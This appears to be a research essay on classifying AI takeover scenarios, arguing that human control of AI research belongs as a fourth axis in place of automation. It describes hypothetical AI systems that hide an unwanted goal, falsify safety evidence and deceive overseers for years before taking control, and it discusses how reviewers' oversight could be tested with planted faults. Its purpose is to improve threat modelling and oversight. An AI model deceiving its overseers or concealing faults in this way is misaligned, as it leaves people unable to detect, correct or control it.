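The best reason for a separate axis is that people could lose control of AI through automated research even if progress were slow. Suppose a laboratory automates nearly all its work, but takeoff still takes fifteen years because experiments need so much compute. Its AI systems design the training and the safety tests for each new model, and people read the systems' summaries. In the third year, one model acquires a goal that people would reject and passes it on to its successors. Each new model is only slightly better than the last, and each passes its tests. Once AI systems run much of the economy, they act on the goal, and nobody at the laboratory still knows enough to find out where it came from.

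Under the 2021 classification, this would be a slow takeover by many systems after an inner alignment failure, like Christiano's story of AI systems that seize control during a crisis. But a slow scenario normally needs an explanation for why people keep deploying dangerous AI for years despite warning signs. The usual explanation is competitive pressure, which keeps companies and countries from stopping even after accidents. In the automated laboratory, people may continue because the AI systems that produce the safety evidence are hiding the problem. An agreement between companies to slow down wouldn't help much unless people also used the time to regain control of the research.

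This story requires AI systems to deceive people for over a decade without a serious mistake. People would have many opportunities to catch them, particularly if rival laboratories or governments tested the models independently. So a slow automated takeover seems less likely than a fast one, but it is still plausible.

Slow scenarios also deserve attention. In a survey, leading researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how it had happened. On average, they gave 16% to a single system that rapidly becomes superintelligent and a total of 34% to two of Christiano's slow scenarios. A framework that can't tell a slow takeoff run by people from one run by AI systems would miss an important distinction within the slow scenarios, which these researchers considered more likely.

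### The case against

Critics of a separate axis can reply that automation and speed usually occur together. Once AI does most of the research, progress will probably be fast for at least a while, even if it slows later. If four out of five automated takeoffs are fast, speed is already strong evidence of who did the research.

This objection isn't decisive, because the accepted axes are also correlated. A sudden jump makes it more likely that one AI system takes over, since one project will usually get there first. The 2021 classification still treats speed and the number of AI actors as separate axes because there are important exceptions, such as Critch's story in which several systems become superintelligent within months.

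A more serious problem is that low automation may not last much longer. If Todd's extrapolation of Claude's share is right, nearly every takeoff at a leading laboratory after mid-2027 would involve high automation, so a separate axis for it would do little to distinguish them. The main exceptions would be small teams that use little AI, and even their research might become highly automated once they started using their new system for it.

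Critics could also treat automation as one cause of speed, as the modelling project does. This works well for fast takeoffs, where it would distinguish a feedback loop from a human discovery or a sudden increase in compute. It doesn't work for slow takeoffs, because a laboratory that automates its research without speeding up has no acceleration to explain, so the framework leaves out its automation even though it still affects oversight. The project's members could solve this by adding an arrow to their diagram from automation directly to loss of control. A simple table of scenarios would need another column.

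Adding a column for automation would make the framework more complicated. The 2021 classification has three variables with two values each, which makes eight possible combinations, and its seven scenarios cover all but one of them. A fourth variable would double the number of combinations to sixteen. Someone would also have to decide whether people or AI systems do the research in five of the seven scenarios, even though those stories work either way and so automation can't be essential to the takeover in them.

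### Human control or the strength of the feedback loop

One alternative to an automation axis is the strength of the feedback loop, meaning how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. This is useful for forecasting because it helps explain why one automated laboratory accelerates and another doesn't. But it would add little to a framework that already has an axis for speed. A strong loop makes takeover more likely mainly by making progress faster, and if two takeoffs are equally fast, the strength of the loop behind them hardly changes what people should do. The strength of the loop is also hard to observe. Chan and colleagues note that estimating the returns to research effort requires data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and companies rarely publish this.

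Human involvement is a better candidate for a separate axis than automation. Suppose AI does 95% of the research in one laboratory, but people choose the aims, understand the important results and can reject any new model. In another laboratory, AI does only half the research, but that half includes training data and safety tests that nobody checks. The second laboratory is probably more dangerous, even though it is less automated.

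The automation variable should cover only AI research before a takeover, and describe how far people understand the main decisions about new models and can overrule them. If it covered human involvement in all of society's important decisions, it would largely repeat the definition of takeover, and every takeover scenario would end with the same value.

People can also appear to be in control when they aren't. A manager who approves every training run without understanding any of them adds no protection. A laboratory could test for this by secretly planting faults in its training data and evaluations, then counting how many its reviewers find. If they found 18 out of 20 one year and 6 out of 20 the next, human control would have weakened, even if the same people had followed the same approval process. The laboratory would have to hide the faults from its AI systems too, or the systems might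 point them out and make the reviewers look better than they are.

A framework for takeover scenarios would do better to add human control of AI research, rather than automation, as its fourth axis, and to treat automation as one cause of both faster progress and weaker control. Human control is closer to what makes automated research dangerous at any speed, and it distinguishes between cases with similar shares of automated work. It does depend partly on speed, since people understand less when they have less time. Measuring automation would still be useful, because a rising automated share is a good reason to check whether reviewers are keeping up.

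| Case | Speed | Do people control the research? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research that keeps accelerating | Fast | Probably not for long | People have neither the time nor the understanding to respond |
| Automated research that compute holds back, with little human checking | Slow | No | Models pass hidden faults on to their successors |
| Automated research that compute holds back, with effective human checking | Slow | Yes | People hand over too much power outside the laboratory |
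| A human discovery or a giant training run | Fast | Yes, at first | A powerful and unfamiliar system appears with little warning |

Who controls the research can change during a takeoff, most abruptly in the last case. A human team may control every step until its new system is finished, then lose that control within days if it lets the system do the next round of research. A framework should therefore record who controls the research when takeoff begins and when, if ever, that changes. A team's decision to let such a system work on its successor may be the last point at which people can easily prevent a takeover.
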